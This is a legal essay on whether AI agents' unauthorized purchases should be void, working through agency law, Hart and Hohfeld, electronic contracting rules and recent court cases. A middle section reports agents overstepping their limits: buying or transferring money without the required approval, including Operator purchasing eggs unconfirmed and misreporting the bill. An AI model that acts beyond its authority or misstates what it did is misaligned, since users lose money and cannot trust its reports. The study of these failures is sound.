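# Making unauthorized AI agent actions legally void rather than merely forbidden

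## What it means for an act to be void, and how that differs from a ban

An AI agent is software that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies now offer agents that shop, place orders and pay, and some have bought things their users never asked for. A legislature can respond with a ban, which attaches a penalty to the act. It can also make the act void, meaning that it has no legal effect, so an unauthorized order creates no debt and an unauthorized sale transfers no property. Engineers can get a similar result by building payment and identity systems that refuse any transaction outside the user's limits. Much of the law needed to void such acts already exists in the rules on agency, contract and payments, though lawmakers wrote most of it with human agents in mind.

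Suppose a firm lets an AI agent order computer parts from three approved sellers and spend up to $2,000 an order. The agent then orders $40,000 of servers from a fourth seller. The firm is the agent's user ("principal" in agency law), the fourth seller is the counterparty, and the order is an out-of-scope act, meaning one outside the limits the user set.

Suppose a firm's AI agent places a $40,000 order without authorization. If the law only bans such orders, the seller ships the goods, the firm owes $40,000, and a regulator may fine somebody months later. The fine might make firms more careful with their next agent, but it doesn't cancel this order. If the law instead makes the order void, nobody is fined, but the firm can refuse to pay, and if the seller sues, the court will find no order to enforce. The firm is worse off if the agent paid at checkout, because it then has a claim against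 the seller but still has to recover the money.

A ban also needs someone who can be penalized for breaking it. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that agency law disciplines human agents by making them liable, sometimes criminally, and that software faces no such penalties. The penalty therefore has to fall on the user, the developer or some other person, who may have had little control over the particular order. If the order is void, it has no legal effect, whether or not anyone is to blame for it.

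### Permission and power

The difference between a void act and a forbidden one rests on the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld's distinction between powers and privileges. *Hohfeld on Rights* (Hohfeld, 1919), an extract from his *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, defines a "privilege" as the absence of a duty not to do something, which is roughly a permission. It defines a "power" as the ability to change legal relations by a voluntary act, such as transferring property or creating a contract. The opposites of a privilege and a power are, respectively, a duty and a disability.

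A person can have the legal power to do something without having permission to do it. Hohfeld gives the example of a landowner who has promised a neighbour never to sell to a certain buyer. The landowner is not permitted to make that sale, but if the landowner signs the deed, the buyer still gets the land and the neighbour gets a claim for breach of promise. Hohfeld also distinguishes permission and legal power from physical power, which is the ability to do whatever the sale requires.

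The firm's agent can submit an order to any seller whose website will take one. The $2,000 limit bans it from ordering $40,000 of servers, but such an order is void only if the agent also lacks the legal power to bind the firm. Sometimes the agent has that power despite the limit, because a user who leads a counterparty to reasonably believe that an agent has authority can be bound by what the agent does.

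Hohfeld described creating an agency relationship as granting legal powers to the agent and imposing matching liabilities on the principal, meaning that the agent can change the principal's legal position. He also complained that the word "authority" was slippery, since lawyers used it both for what the principal told the agent and for the powers that resulted. "The agent had no authority to buy those servers" can still mean either that the firm told the agent not to buy them or that the firm owes nothing for them. A firm that forbade the purchase may still owe the money.

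Hohfeld defined a power in terms of human volition, so on his own terms an AI agent, which is not a legal person, cannot hold one. More accurately, the law may treat the agent's output as a fact that changes the firm's legal position. Boer and Sileno's *Anchoring Distributed Agency* nonetheless applies both duties and powers to software, pairing duties with an agent's commitments and powers with its abilities. On that mapping, taking away a power resembles putting a tool out of the agent's reach, whereas a ban resembles an instruction not to use it.

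### Whether nullity is a kind of punishment

One might object that voidness is just a ban with an unusual penalty. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this objection in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), while arguing against the theory that all law consists of orders backed by threats. Rules about making wills and contracts look like counterexamples, since they don't order anyone to do anything. Defenders of the theory answered that such rules do threaten people, with nullity. They argued that a person is disappointed to learn that a promise can't be enforced because it had neither a seal nor anything given in return. The prospect of an invalid will leads people to find two witnesses, much as the prospect of prison leads them to obey the criminal law.

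The argument has some force for AI agents. A seller who knows that orders beyond an agent's authority are worthless has a reason to check the agent's limits before shipping $40,000 of servers. To an observer, that check looks much like an effort to avoid a fine.

Hart thought it was confused to treat nullity as a sanction. His first reason was that nullity often doesn't harm the person who failed to meet the condition for validity. Someone whom a creditor sues on a contract, for example, is relieved to learn that it isn't binding. Hart treated this as a minor point, but for AI agents it is arguably the most practical one in his chapter. Voidness helps the firm whose agent broke the limit and disappoints the seller, so any deterrent effect would fall mainly on the seller.

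His weightier objection was that punishment and nullity serve different purposes. Criminal law is meant to suppress the conduct it punishes, but the rules on contractual form only withhold recognition from informal promises and are not meant to suppress them. Treating nullity as a sanction would be like thinking that a game's scoring rules exist to eliminate every move except kicking goals.

He also tested whether each kind of rule could exist without its penalty or nullity. A rule against assault would still set an intelligible standard of behaviour without the penalty, but the rule that a will needs two witnesses would not exist without nullity, because the rule consists of making a will invalid if it lacks them.

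The objection from purpose seems weaker here than it was for wills, because a legislature that voided out-of-scope purchases would probably want fewer of them. But the logical test still applies. If the $40,000 order binds the firm anyway, the $2,000 figure was an instruction rather than a limit on the agent's legal power, perhaps backed by a fine or a damages claim.

Hart also answered a different attempt to save the theory, which he found in an extreme form in the work of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. On that view, every genuine law directs officials to apply sanctions, and the witness rule merely states one of the conditions for applying them. Hart replied that one could also recast all the rules of cricket as directions to the umpire and the scorer, but would then lose sight of how players use them. *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign*, written against Hart, argues that even contract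 law ultimately consists of commands backed by force. Kramer, in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, endorses Hart's objections but finds that Hart himself neglected power-conferring laws at key points in his later theorizing. The command theorists do have a practical point, because a firm that has already paid for the servers needs a court that can force the seller to return the money.

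### Five ways for the order to fail

"Void" is a strong word, and people often use it loosely for several weaker results.

A void order has no legal effect from the start, and nothing anyone does later can change that. The firm doesn't have to pay for the servers, the seller doesn't have to deliver them, and any that have already arrived still belong to the seller. If the firm later finds that it could use the servers, it can't approve the order retroactively and has to place a new one at whatever price the seller then asks.

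A voidable order has legal effect until a party entitled to cancel it does so. The firm owes $40,000 in the morning, and goes on owing it if nobody reads the agent's log. Hart described a similar kind of judicial act. English county courts at the time could hear claims to land only up to an annual value of £100. If a judge made an order about more valuable land, the order was defective, but it remained in force and officials would enforce it until a higher court quashed it. Hart explained this on grounds of public order, because people need to be able to rely on a court's decision until a superior court certifies that it is invalid.

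An unenforceable contract is a real contract, but a court will not compel anyone to perform it. Contracts that the law requires to be in signed writing are often unenforceable when the signature is missing. The fourth seller could not sue for its $40,000. But if the agent has already paid and the seller is willing to deliver, the firm generally can't get the money back, because it paid under a real contract. Unenforceability therefore gives almost no protection to a firm whose agent pays when it orders.

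Sometimes the only defect in an order is that the law does not attribute it to the firm whose agent placed it. The order then does not bind the firm. It differs from a void order because the firm may ratify it, which means adopting it later and taking on both the servers and the bill. A human agent who exceeds their authority may be personally liable. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent authorized to spend $100 on a delivery spends $150 and may have to pay the extra $50. A software agent has no assets, so a seller that loses its claim against the firm may find nobody else to sue, except conceivably the company that built or runs the agent.

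The order is blocked when a technical system refuses it and the transaction never takes place. Boer and Sileno call this ex-ante enforcement and contrast it with the ex-post enforcement typical of courts. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is one attempt to build it. As *ActWithin* (2026) describes version 0.2, the user signs mandates, which are digital records of what the agent may buy or pay. The merchant then checks authorization for the checkout, while the provider of the payment credential and any payment network involved check authorization for the payment. The merchant's payment processor checks what the credential covers. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposal, describes a case close to the running example. An agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor by itself, but its proposed $50,000 payment to a new vendor waits for approval from two people. Their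 approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's standing limits.

Blocking fails if the system checks an old limit. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company authorizes a procurement agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realizes it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Because the seller belongs to another organization, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

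Blocking a payment also doesn't void the contract. If the agent had already concluded a binding sale with the fourth seller, the firm would still owe $40,000 after its card was declined.

### Why third parties care

So far, only two parties have had anything to lose. Suppose instead that the firm's agent sells surplus computers rather than buying parts. It exceeds its limits by selling a batch to a dealer, who resells it to a school that pays a fair price and suspects nothing.

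If the first sale was void, the dealer never owned the computers and could not transfer ownership to the school. The firm can reclaim them from the school, or claim their value, and the school has to seek its money back from the dealer. If the first sale was voidable, the dealer owned the computers until the firm cancelled. A school that bought before then keeps them, and the firm can claim only against the dealer. Under Section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, a person with voidable title can transfer good title to a good-faith purchaser for value. In Hohfeld's terms, the dealer had a power to make the school the owner, whether or not the dealer was permitted to use that power.

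In two English cases involving similar frauds and equally innocent third parties, the outcome depended on whether the contract was void or only voidable. In *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878), a fraudster ordered handkerchiefs by post, using a name like that of a respectable firm, and resold them. The House of Lords held that there had never been a contract, so the buyer had to pay the manufacturers. In *Phillips v Brooks* (1919), a fraudster posed as a well-known gentleman in a jeweller's shop, paid for a ring with a worthless cheque, and pledged it to a pawnbroker. The court held that this contract was only voidable, so the pawnbroker's claim to the ring was good.

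A school buying second-hand computers can't see the private spending limits of an AI agent involved two transactions earlier. Making unauthorized acts fully void would give users the most protection, but it would make every later buyer bear a risk they can't inspect. That is a serious argument for making such acts voidable instead, at least where goods are likely to be resold.

### Acts that need an institution's recognition

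Hart remarked that without power-conferring rules there could be no buying, selling, gifts, wills or marriages, because these things consist in the valid exercise of legal powers. A purchase is therefore an institutional act, which exists only as long as courts, banks and registries treat certain words or messages as having effect. Contracts and transfers of title are the clearest examples of such acts.

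Other acts work physically or computationally. An agent can delete a database or break into a server without anyone recognizing the act as valid, and declaring the deletion void would not restore the records.

Many transactions combine institutional acts with physical ones. The contract for the servers is institutional, but their delivery is physical. How easily a payment can be undone depends on the system that carries it. A bank transfer is a set of ledger entries, which banks can correct with further entries, at least until the payment reaches finality, the point after which the system no longer allows a reversal. A payment in a digital token on a public blockchain is harder to undo. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had agents pay for data in the dollar-linked token USDC, and note that correcting an agent's work after such a payment settles does not reverse the transfer.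 A court could hold the payment void and order the recipient to return the money, but the tokens would stay where they were until the recipient complied.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

In the best-known case, which the AI Incident Database dates to February 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He describes the case in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had logged Operator in to grocery services, which gave it access to his saved cards there. It found eggs for $13.19 on Instacart and bought them. With the tip and fees the bill came to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and acknowledged that it had fallen short of its safeguards.

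A similar case appears in InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news item that relays another outlet's report. A user wanted only to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, paid with the refund, and skipped the usual confirmation step.

Anecdotes like these are weak evidence of frequency, and simulations are better. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on banking tasks in which they had to obtain approval for a specific action and amount before executing it. On nine audited tasks, a Gemini model broke this requirement in 17 of 64 attempts that reached execution, OpenAI's Sol in 13 of 63, Anthropic's Opus in 11 of 61, and Grok in none of 67. The total was 41 of 255, or about 16%, although five of Sol's failures were payments $20.47 below the approved amount. In one run, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650,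 read a revised approval request as pending, and transferred $51,800 anyway.

Chen and colleagues gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers and small budgets. They accessed the models through a gateway run by their employer. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those involved a payment or budget error. Most of the problems came from paying twice or paying above the listed price. Only ten runs failed mainly because the agent accepted an expired quote or used an unapproved seller, which is the nearest match to the case of the fourth seller in the example. Results varied widely between models. Three made no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers.

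The type of limit seems to matter as much as the model. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 models, some of them fairly old, on simulated shopping decisions. When the price exceeded a stated budget ceiling, the models bought in only 0.4% of cases. Fifteen people playing the shopper also said how far they would let an agent go without checking back. When they would have withheld permission for an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway 39% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. A written policy fitted to each person's answers lowered that range to 11% to 48%. The 15 people disagreed with one another considerably, so these figures are measured against an imprecise standard, but the gap between 0.4% and 39% is hard to attribute to noise.

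None of this gives a rate for real purchases. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, still requires a person to approve each purchase. Wagman (2026) expects that safeguard to disappear in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, and worries about a less obvious failure than the $40,000 order. A user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday, and it books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, within budget and from merchants who deliver exactly what it ordered. Wagman finds no rule for who bears that loss. To treat the booking as void, a court would first have to work out what the user had meant.

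## When agency law binds a user to what an AI agent did without authority

Courts have long had to decide what an absent person authorized someone else to do, and who bears the loss when the other person exceeded that authority. American courts usually start from the Restatement, a summary of case law that judges follow closely even though it isn't a statute. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out its main rules.

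A court first asks whether the agent had actual authority and, if not, whether it had apparent authority. If it had neither, the user is still bound if they ratified the act or are estopped (barred by their own conduct) from denying the agent's authority. Otherwise, the act does not bind the user, and the counterparty can claim only against the agent.

Judges developed these rules for human agents, and scholars disagree about whether they cover software. We first assume that they do and apply them to the $40,000 server order, which makes the disagreement easier to follow.

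### What the firm allowed

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to do so. Express authority covers what the principal spelled out, and implied authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to carrying that out. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but not a gaming system.

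Courts can read implied authority narrowly. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a Nebraska case that Open Casebook reproduces, Frank Koricic had signed his elderly mother's medical papers for years. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission documents, including an optional agreement to arbitrate any dispute. After her death he sued the home for negligence, and the home tried to enforce that agreement against her estate. The court held that he had authority to sign whatever admission required, but not to give up his mother's right to a jury trial. The home had the burden of proving his authority and did not meet it.

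The server order is an easier case. Implied authority can't cover a purchase from an unapproved seller at twenty times the $2,000 cap, though it might cover a delivery charge that takes an approved seller's order slightly over the cap.

Few users spell out exactly what an agent may do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't name the platform, the kinds of deal the agent may make or the customers it may target, so the agent has to use discretion. Under the Restatement's commentary, an agent in that position must reasonably infer what the principal wants.

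A looser instruction authorizes more acts, and a rule that voids unauthorized acts does not protect the user from those. If the firm had said only "keep our systems running", a $40,000 order placed after its old servers failed might well have been authorized, even if the firm did not expect it. The user whose agent booked holiday flights for the wrong weekend would have to pay if a reasonable agent could have read the instruction to mean that weekend.

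The test also depends on what the agent believed. Kolt points out that researchers still can't reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". That may matter less than it seems, because under section 2.02 of the Restatement the question is mostly how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have read the instructions, and a court can answer that from the instructions and the surrounding facts. The exception is when the agent actually knew that the principal intended a particular meaning. A log showing that the firm had already told the agent that "parts" doesn't include servers would probably be good enough evidence of that knowledge.

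### What the seller could reasonably believe

If the agent lacked actual authority, the seller's best argument is apparent authority. Section 2.03 defines this as a power to affect the principal's legal relations. The power exists when a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct.

The seller's belief that the agent had authority must come from something the firm did. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, states that the acts of the alleged agent can never create apparent authority by themselves. This rule is useful for agents built on language models, which can write almost anything to a seller. If the agent claims to have approval for purchases up to $50,000, that claim alone doesn't bind the firm. The instruction also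 requires the seller to have relied on the firm's conduct to its own detriment, which section 2.03 doesn't require. A seller that has shipped $40,000 of servers will easily meet that condition.

If the seller had seen the $2,000 limit, perhaps in the firm's purchasing terms, it could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority to spend $40,000, so the order would not bind the firm. A limit protects the user if the counterparty knows about it, which is why some engineers want agents to carry credentials that display their limits.

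Now suppose the seller had supplied the firm for a year. The agent had placed orders of $25,000, $30,000 and $38,000, and the firm had paid each invoice on time. The firm then adopted the $2,000 limit and entered it in the agent's settings, but didn't tell any seller. The next order, for $40,000, binds the firm. The firm had shown the seller that its agent could place orders of about that size by paying the earlier invoices, and a setting the seller couldn't see doesn't undo that.

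Alexi, a legal research company, suggests that the principal is bound because one of two innocent parties has to bear the loss, and the principal was arguably better placed to find out whether the agent was trustworthy. Singapore Law Watch argues that if the law recognized only actual authority, counterparties would have to investigate an agent's authority before dealing, which would make trade slower and more expensive. Both reasons seem to apply at least as strongly to software, since the firm chose the agent, wrote its instructions and could have tested it, while the seller saw only an order.

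The outcome is least certain when the seller has never dealt with the firm and saw no limit on the program's authority. The seller receives an order from a program that identifies itself as the firm's purchasing agent and gives a delivery address. The firm can't rely on a limit the seller didn't know about, but the seller must still show that something the firm said or did suggested the program had authority. With a human buyer, a job title is often enough, because sellers know roughly what a purchasing manager may spend. No such custom exists yet for purchasing software.

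The firm did give the agent a company email address, a login and perhaps a card, and a court might treat that as enough to bind the firm. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects disputes to depend on such permissions and credentials, and on how the company presented the agent's authority to others. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, finds no settled answer to whether a consumer who sets up a shopping agent gives it apparent authority by doing so. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also leaves open whether a credential shown to a counterparty is itself a representation by the user, including when it misstates the limits the user set. A new seller that relied only on the agent's claim of authority for a $40,000 order should probably lose, but one that had successfully charged a company card has a better argument.

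Sometimes the seller doesn't know that an agent is involved, because the agent shops through its user's own account and looks like the user. Apparent authority fits this case badly, since a seller unaware of the agent has no belief about its authority. The seller would have to argue instead that the order was the user's own.

Section 2.06 covers cases where the seller knows about the agent but not the principal. Suppose a buying service orders the servers for the firm but in its own name. The firm can't rely on instructions that cut the service's authority below what a seller who knew about the firm would reasonably have assumed.

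### Authority that survives its withdrawal

Under section 3.10, a user can withdraw an agent's actual authority at any time, including when they discover that it is misbehaving. The withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it. But under section 3.11, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized.

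In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had allowed his wife to buy goods on credit from a tradesman. He then became insane, which in the court's view ended her actual authority, but she kept ordering from the tradesman. When the husband recovered, he refused to pay for the later orders. The Court of Appeal made him pay because he had held his wife out as his agent and the tradesman had no notice of his illness.

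If a firm cancels its AI agent's authority on Monday, a copy still running on a vendor's servers with a stored login may place another order on Tuesday. A seller that has filled the agent's orders for a year, and still believes the agent is authorized, can probably hold the firm to this one too. Changing the agent's settings withdraws its permission but doesn't change what sellers believe. The firm can write to every seller that knows of the agent, or it can disable the login and the card so that the order never goes through. With software, disabling them is usually much faster, and it also stops orders to sellers the firm has forgotten about.

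### Silence, and keeping the servers

Even if the agent had no apparent authority, the firm can become liable by failing to speak up. Under section 2.05, estoppel applies when someone justifiably changes position to their detriment because they believe a transaction is on the firm's account. The firm must have caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and taken no reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose the firm's IT manager sees the agent negotiating with the fourth seller and assumes a colleague will deal with it. The seller hears nothing from the firm and buys the servers from a manufacturer to fill the order. The firm may then be liable, even though it never suggested to the seller that the agent had authority.

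A user who approves an agent's unauthorized act afterwards is bound by it, under a rule called ratification. An American Law Institute note on a Ninth Circuit case quotes the Restatement's definition, under which the act then has effect as if the agent had actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious and affirmative decision to approve the act, made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

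Keeping the goods can amount to such a decision. According to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, an old American treatise, a principal who knows the material facts and keeps the benefits of an unauthorized contract has ratified it. Page adds that a principal who ratifies without full knowledge can generally undo it, except perhaps against people who have relied on it in good faith. Suppose the servers arrive on Wednesday, the warehouse scans them in and the accounting software pays the invoice. The firm probably hasn't ratified the purchase yet, because nobody there knows that the agent exceeded its limit. If a manager reads the agent's log on Friday, sees what happened and has the servers installed anyway, the firm owes the $40,000.

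The firm can't ratify only the parts of the order it likes. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction with notes on the case law, states that a principal may not take a transaction's benefits without its burdens. The firm therefore can't keep the servers and offer $2,000 for them on the ground that this was the agent's limit. To get out of the order, it should promptly tell the seller and return everything.

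Ratification requires knowledge of what the agent did, which gives firms a reason not to read their agents' logs. Estoppel partly corrects this, but it applies only if the firm caused the seller to believe the agent had authority or knew that the seller believed it.

Ratification also gives the firm an option that the seller lacks. The firm can adopt the bargain if the price of servers rises after the order, and refuse it if the price falls. Section 4.05 of the full Restatement limits this option. Ratification comes too late if the seller has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding the seller to the deal would be unfair. Even so, a seller that learns the agent had no authority would be wise to withdraw quickly.

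### When the agent has to pay

If the seller can't hold the firm to the order, a human agent who placed it would be liable instead. As Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, a person who purports to contract for someone else impliedly promises the third party that they have authority to do so. An agent who breaks that promise owes damages, which under section 6.10 of the Restatement include the benefit the third party expected from the contract. Suppose the seller gets its servers back and can resell them for only $33,000. A human purchasing clerk who had placed the order would owe the seller the $7,000 difference from the contract price, even if the clerk honestly believed the purchase was authorized.

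Woodward notes in *The Law Of Quasi Contracts* that an agent who in good faith discloses all the facts about their authority gives no warranty of it, because the third party can then judge for itself. A seller that had seen the $2,000 limit would therefore have no claim against the clerk either.

An AI agent has no assets to pay such damages with. In an economic analysis of agency law, Rasmusen (2004) considered the most interesting cases to be those in which the principal and the third party have to share a loss because the agent can't pay, or because making the agent pay would be inefficient. Human agents often can't pay, since few clerks could cover a large corporate order, and AI agents never can. The seller bears the $7,000 loss if the order doesn't bind the firm; otherwise, the firm has to pay for servers it never wanted.

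The seller might try to sue the agent's developer. But the developer didn't purport to contract on the firm's behalf and may never have heard of either party, so the implied warranty seems a poor fit. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarizes work by Christina Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep a hidden influence over how the agents behave. Lee argues that because developers fall outside the existing categories of agency law, courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. Lee proposes extending fiduciary duties such as loyalty to take account of developers, which would be new law.

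### Whether software can be an agent at all

The Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, says that a computer program can't act as a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The rules themselves are consistent with this. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and section 3.05 allows any "person" to be given power to affect someone else's legal relations. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency and partnership, also states that a program can't be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

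Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but finds the support for it rather thin. The Restatement's words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology changes. It also cites only one article in support, published by Joseph Sommer in 2000, and doesn't mention earlier scholarship that disagreed. Sommer compared such software to a programmed machine that responds to its internal programming and external inputs. Kolt considers that description outdated because AI agents can now deceive people and strategically withhold information.

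Other scholars have reached the Restatement's conclusion with their own arguments. Anthony Bellia argued in *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001) that treating bots as agents with actual authority would create a relationship unrecognizable as one of principal and agent. He reasoned partly that bots follow their programmers' instructions without exercising judgment, which is much less convincing now. The rest of his reasoning holds up better, because a program still can't consent to the relationship, owe its user a duty or pay damages for breaching one. Shawn Bayern objects on more practical grounds in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that agency law needlessly complicates the legal response to unexpected behaviour by algorithms and introduces ambiguities it is badly equipped to resolve.

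Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the fullest case for applying agency law in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). If the law treats a program as only a tool, its user is in principle bound by everything it does, including contracts the user never wanted and the counterparty had reason to doubt. Agency law limits this through the concept of authority. Chopra and White also treat agency as a matter of degree, so the case for applying agency law is stronger for more autonomous programs. Matthew Scherer added in 2018 that agency law already assumes an intelligent agent with discretion, who may depart from the principal's expectations and sometimes act directly against instructions. An AI agent that buys $40,000 of servers without authority fits this description.

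Simon Chesterman's objection, which Kolt also quotes, is harder for supporters to answer. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, because the law presumes that the agent is responsible for those acts. Software can't bear that responsibility, so Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful where AI systems act most unpredictably. If such an act hurt someone, the user wouldn't be liable and there would be nobody else to pay.

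The objection seems right for harm to bystanders, but it is weaker for contracts, where the seller can decline an order or ask the firm to confirm it. Leaving the loss with a seller that accepted a $40,000 order from an unknown program might be the better rule if it leads sellers to confirm such orders.

Two recent articles use agency law without arguing that it applies directly. Kolt uses it to analyze problems that AI agents share with human ones, such as ambiguous authority, hidden information, disloyalty and unsupervised delegation, but expressly doesn't examine its legal application to AI agents. Kolt argues that the usual remedies may not work, because financial incentives may fail to change what software does and people may be unable to monitor agents that work at great speed and scale. Kolt concludes that governing AI agents requires new technical and legal infrastructure, including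 rules that divide liability among those who design, operate and use them.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more sceptical of the analogy. They regard AI agents as fundamentally software and think directly applying agency law is not the best way to understand or manage them. They worry that treating software as a human representative helps people who want to argue that it has achieved general intelligence or even consciousness. They instead use agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineering for solutions. One is the API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. If the fourth seller's API accepts orders only from registered buyers, for instance, the firm's agent can't place one, whatever it has inferred from its instructions. They also want developers to train agents to respect duties of loyalty,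 which they find missing from current computer science.

This approach makes an out-of-scope order less likely. If one goes through anyway, a court has to choose a legal theory, and that choice can decide who pays.

### What changes if the agent is only a tool

If the law treats the agent as a tool, the firm itself placed the $40,000 order. The seller doesn't need to prove actual or apparent authority, just as it wouldn't if an employee had typed an extra zero. This puts the seller in a much stronger starting position, though the firm can still argue that the order was a mistake, and electronic contracting statutes have their own tests for attributing a program's acts to a person.

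The tool theory gives the most help to the seller that had never dealt with the firm. That seller needs to show only that the order came from the firm's software. Under agency law, it had to point to something the firm did to suggest that the agent had authority, and it might well have failed. The theory gives less help to a seller that had seen the $2,000 limit. Knowing the limit no longer automatically defeats that seller's claim, but it helps the firm prove that the seller knew something had gone wrong. The theory makes little difference to a seller with a year of paid invoices, because the firm owes the money either way.

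If the law treats the AI agent as a tool, cancelling its authority also matters less, because a tool has no authority to cancel. If the firm left the software running with a valid login, the Tuesday order for servers looks like the firm's own carelessness. The firm might also be unable to ratify the order. In the case described in the American Law Institute note, about an unauthorized advertising text message, the Ninth Circuit held that companies could not ratify an act by someone who was neither their agent nor purporting to be. Read literally, that would prevent a firm from ratifying anything a mere tool did. The firm could still make a new contract by accepting the servers.

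Describing an AI agent as a mere tool holds companies responsible for it, which is often why people describe it that way, but it also removes most of the user's protection against unauthorized purchases. A user who wants an out-of-scope order to have no effect is better off if a court treats the agent as having limited authority.

A court could also borrow part of agency law without calling the software an agent. Section 2.03 could arguably allow this because it refers to apparent authority held by "an agent or other actor", although section 3.05 refers to persons. The Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that existing apparent authority doctrine covers customer service chatbots and that courts can apply it without recognizing AI as a legal person. The same reasoning would let a firm rely on a spending limit that the seller had seen.

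### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether an AI agent had authority to make a contract for its user. Two recent decisions on closely related questions suggest different answers.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued the company behind Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon's computer-access claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court read "whoever" in the statute to mean a person and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person, for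 statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026).

If a court applied that reasoning to contracts, the firm in the example would have ordered the servers itself. There are good reasons not to extend it that far. The judges wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for agentic AI, and PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) stresses that the outcome depended heavily on Comet's design, in which the user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. The same statute might produce a different result for an agent that runs on its developer's servers.

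A commentary in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, proposes replacing the test based on design with one from agency law. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would be presumed to share the user's authorization, but would lose it once the agent began to serve the provider's own purposes. That test wouldn't settle the server order, since an agent can exceed its instructions without serving anyone else.

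The Hangzhou Internet Court in China considered whether an AI system's promise could bind the company that provided the system. Sixth Tone reports that a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025, and the chatbot invented a campus. When Liang presented contrary evidence, the chatbot promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. Gowling WLG reports that the chatbot had promised 100,000 yuan.

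The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) dates the judgment to 29 December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the court held that AI can't form a legally binding intention of its own. It also found that the chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and saw no evidence the company had used it as a tool to communicate a promise to pay.

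The Ninth Circuit and the Hangzhou court both started from the premise that software is not a person. The Ninth Circuit therefore attributed the software's acts to its user, but the Hangzhou court attributed the chatbot's promise to nobody. The facts explain some of the difference. Comet's users had asked it to shop, whereas the Chinese company had never asked its chatbot to offer compensation. The firm in the example falls between these two cases, since it asked its agent to buy computer parts, but not these servers and not from this seller.

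## Electronic contracting statutes and the rules on mistake

Legislatures have been writing rules for contracts between computers since the 1990s, mainly to stop people from escaping fair bargains. A buyer who regretted an automated purchase could have argued that no human had agreed to it. If courts had accepted that argument, nobody could have relied on automated orders. The statutes therefore start from the position that automated contracts are valid. A party cannot refuse to perform just because no human agreed to the contract, but the statutes mostly leave other law to decide whether, for example, a firm owes $40,000 for servers it never wanted.

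### Contracts without a human

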